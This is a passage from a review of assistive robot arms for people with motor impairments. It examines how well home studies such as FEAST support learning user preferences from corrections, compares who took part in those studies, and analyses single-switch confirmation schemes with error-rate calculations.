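To find out what the user wants, the robot can later show its old and new behaviour and let the user choose between them without knowing which is which. *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to time each bite, compared three timing methods this way. The wearable method won 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone but 67% when they ate in company. *WAFFLE* suggests that conversation and the small number of trials made the methods harder to compare. In a later phase, participants with motor impairments strongly supported the overall result.

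A single user would need to make several such choices. A user with no preference has a 6% chance of picking the new behaviour at least six times out of seven. A user who prefers it, and whose answers register correctly 85% of the time, has a 72% chance of doing so. Seven comparisons would take about five minutes at the pace Shankar and colleagues recorded.

The designer can also count how often the user undoes what the robot learned, without asking extra questions. But a tired user leaves some mistakes alone. If they undo only 30% of the wrong changes, three undone changes suggest about ten wrong ones.

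Some reversals happen because the robot can't represent the user's preference, not because it learned the wrong one. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a diner who wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges and less on chicken. The feeding robot had a single setting for dipping, so the diner had to keep changing it between bites. A count of reversals would wrongly suggest that the diner was indecisive.

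In their review of assistive robots, Nanavati and colleagues warn that users don't always want what researchers measure, and they recommend methods for experiments on one person. For example, an arm could use its old behaviour on five randomly chosen days and its new behaviour on five others. The designer could compare how often the user corrects each behaviour, and ask the user which days went better.

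### Robots that disabled people used at home

The best evidence would come from disabled people who lived for months with an arm that learned from their corrections. The available home studies are much shorter, and their robots adapted in other ways.

FEAST is a robot arm that feeds its user, brings them a drink and wipes their mouth. Over five days in January 2025, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues tested it in the homes of two people, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury in the neck. Each had an introductory meal and then three more. Averaged across meals, the robot succeeded 89% of the time at picking up food and 93% of the time at delivering it. Researchers had to intervene 18 times in total.

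Users changed FEAST's behaviour by typing or speaking requests, such as "Feed me as fast as you can". A language model translated each request into new settings, software checked that they were safe, and the model then summarised the change. When one user asked for a button press to end each sip, the system also made the same change for bites and mouth-wiping. The user noticed the mistake in the summary and fixed it after asking questions and rewording the request. If a robot changes its weights without telling the user, the user has no summary in which to notice such a mistake.

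An occupational therapist also customised FEAST for ten invented scenarios and preferred the customised version to the default every time. However, the therapist had chosen the changes and knew which version was which.

Users of FEAST often forgot its settings during the study. One set a timer to 100 seconds, then found during a dinner conversation that this was too short. A preference that someone confirms when eating alone may therefore be wrong when they eat with others. Jenamani and colleagues leave long-term preference learning to future work.

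In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested another feeding arm on a university campus with six people who had motor impairments. One of them, who used a mouth joystick, then ate ten meals at home with the arm over five days. In five of those meals, the arm picked up at least 80% of bites by itself. It used online learning to choose among seven ways of picking up food, but the user set its positions himself.

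A robot could easily misread one of his adjustments. When poor lighting made the arm's face detection unreliable, he steered the fork to his mouth himself, and he chose a resting position from which he could bring it there by turning a single joint with one button. A robot that learned from this choice might infer that he liked the arm to rest there, when he wanted to save effort. He also said that without the researchers present, he would have worked between bites and taken much longer to eat, so a user's choices can depend on who is waiting.

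In two other home studies, researchers adapted the interface. In *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a non-speaking man with quadriplegia spent seven days steering a mobile robot with head movements and a one-button clicker. Researchers revised the click patterns twice in response to his feedback. In the twelve-day study *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, one man controlled a robot with muscle signals from his forearms. Researchers retrained the software on prompted gestures, typically twice a day, mostly because the sensor sleeve had shifted or its electrical contact had changed. Such adaptation helps the robot recognise what a user is doing, but not what they want from the task.

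*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests with eight people with motor impairments and more than 130 feedings in one man's home. These feedings could supply plenty of corrections, but none of these home studies describes a robot that learned a preference from corrections. The home users were also unusually experienced. Both people who took FEAST home and the man who ate ten meals with the other feeding arm had helped develop the systems, and Padmanabha and colleagues' participant had taken part in many robotics studies.

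In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults taught tasks to a pair of Jaco arms over up to three visits. They started with assigned tasks and chose their own on the last visit. The study also compares what people expect the robot to do with what it does. An assistive arm could similarly ask the user to predict its next movement. If they expect it to carry a cup low and it is about to carry it high, they may have misunderstood a change they approved earlier.

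### Who took part in the studies

The table compares the main studies of learning with those in which disabled people used or evaluated a robot.

| Study | Participants | Motor impairments | Interface | Goal | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losey and colleagues | 10 and 12 | None reported | Pushing an arm | Assigned | Learned weights, path errors, effort, ratings |
| Losey and O'Malley | 12 | None reported | Pushing a three-joint robot | Assigned | Time spent correcting, smoothness |
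| Bobu and colleagues | 12 | None reported | Pushing an arm | Assigned | Regret, changes in weights, ratings |
| Mehta and Losey | 15 | None reported | Guiding and pushing an arm, ranking its paths | Assigned | Performance on the task taught |
| Jin and colleagues | 17 | None reported | Keyboard, simulated robots | Assigned | Success, number of corrections |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 | None reported | Two-axis joystick | Assigned | Accuracy of the learned objective, ratings |
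| Chen and colleagues | 12 | None reported | Gaze and a button, simulated arm | Assigned | Success on the first try, ratings |
| Nejati Javaremi and colleagues | 2 | Spinal cord injury | Sip-and-puff | Assigned | Collisions, mode switches, time, workload |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 | Paralysis | Speech or typing | Their own | Time, workload, agreement with inferred rules |
| Jenamani and colleagues, *FEAST* | 2 | Multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury | Tablet, speech, gestures, buttons | Their own | Success, interventions, workload, ratings |
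| Nanavati and colleagues, feeding arm | 6, one also at home | Spinal cord injury, arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) | Phone or tablet, by touch, stylus, voice or mouth joystick | Their own | Success, workload, usability |

The first five studies in the table tested robots that learned from corrections. The 78 participants across these studies had no reported motor impairments, and researchers assigned all the goals. The disabled people who pursued their own goals expressed them through requests, comments or settings rather than corrections. No study in the table tested whether a robot can learn a disabled user's own preference from that user's corrections.

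Participants who are assigned a goal know what counts as right, so a study that assigns goals can't show whether they would notice a cup carried 5 cm too high, care enough to correct it, or want the same height a week later. Student participants can also push the arm again when the robot learns the wrong preference. If a sip-and-puff user needs several mode switches to make the same correction, they may leave the mistake alone, so a method that recovers from its mistakes in the laboratory may not do so at home.

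Shankar and colleagues came closest to checking people's own preferences, because participants reviewed the rules inferred from their comments and mostly approved them. However, each person saw only their own rules, and might also have approved a sensible set written for anyone. Mixing in another participant's rules would have shown whether people could recognise their own.

### Confirming a change with one switch

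A person who can press only one switch can answer questions through a scanning menu, like the scrolling list of control modes on some sip-and-puff arms. A designer could combine such a menu with the tests above:

1. When the robot has enough evidence for a change, it keeps its old behaviour and displays a plain question, such as "Carry drinks lower, about a hand's width above the table?"
2. "Yes", "no" and "not sure" light up in turn. If the user doesn't press, nothing changes.
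3. On another day, the arm carries an empty cup twice, once the old way and once the new way, in random order. The user picks one.
4. If both answers favour the change, the robot adopts it and saves the old behaviour. "Go back" stays in the menu and restores it with one press.

A written question about the learned preference is quick to answer, but the user may picture something different from what the arm will do. Seeing the motions can reveal a side effect, such as the arm tipping the cup as well as holding it lower. The man who used Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues' feeding arm at home did something similar when he adjusted its resting position and tried the motion until it cleared his computer. Software should write the question from a fixed template, since Jenamani and colleagues warn that a language model can make mistakes both in the changes it makes and in its explanations of them.

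Some users could skip the scanning. The participant in Padmanabha and colleagues' study gave four signals with one button: a single, double or triple click, and a long press. Three of these could mean "yes", "no" and "go back". The emergency stop should have its own control.

Suppose a user's answers register correctly 85% of the time. If the robot proposes a wrong change and the user means "no", one answer confirms it by mistake 15% of the time. Two independent answers both confirm it 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, or about 2%. The extra protection has a price, because two answers also confirm a right change only 72% of the time. Asking again after a disagreement helps:

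| Rule for adopting a change | Wrong changes adopted | Right changes adopted | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 15% | 85% | 1 |
| Two yeses, stopping at the first no | 2% | 72% | 1.2 if wrong, 1.9 if right |
| Best of three | 6% | 94% | 2.3 |
| Continue until one answer leads by two | 3% | 97% | 2.7 |

Requiring two yeses suits changes that could hurt the user, such as moving a hot drink closer to the user's face. For most other changes, repeating the question until one answer leads by two is probably worth the extra effort, because when the robot rejects a correct change, the user has to keep correcting the same fault.

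These figures assume that errors are independent, but those on the same day often aren't. Suppose 97% of answers register correctly on seven days out of ten, but only 57% do on the other three, when the user is tired or the switch has slipped. The average is still 85%, but two answers on the same day would confirm a wrong change 6% of the time. Answers a few seconds apart are even more likely to share an error. The muscle-signal system in the twelve-day home study issues a command only if at least six of 11 consecutive readings agree. This filters out brief errors, but a sleeve that has slipped can affect all 11 readings.

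Asking again a day later doesn't help if the cause of a wrong answer persists. If the user misunderstands one question in 20 and gives the same wrong answer every time, two answers on different days confirm a wrong change about 6% of the time, even with the same overall accuracy. More repetition can't reduce this below 5%. Changing the form of the question can, which is another reason for the robot to show two motions after asking in a sentence. If it has to use words both times, it can reverse the second question and ask whether to keep carrying drinks high. A user who says yes to everything would then contradict themselves, and the robot wouldn't change its behaviour.

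The designer also has to measure the 85% rate by asking questions with known answers, such as whether the cup is on the table. As with misread puffs, 20 trials leave a wide margin of error. The true rate could be as low as 62%, in which case two independent answers would confirm a wrong change 14% of the time.

Making changes easy to undo limits the harm from the remaining mistakes. If a user who dislikes a change has a 30% chance of undoing it on any given day, there is an 8% chance that it will still be in place after a week. But someone who has given up, or forgotten that they can undo the change, may never do so. After the first week, the robot should therefore offer to restore the old behaviour.
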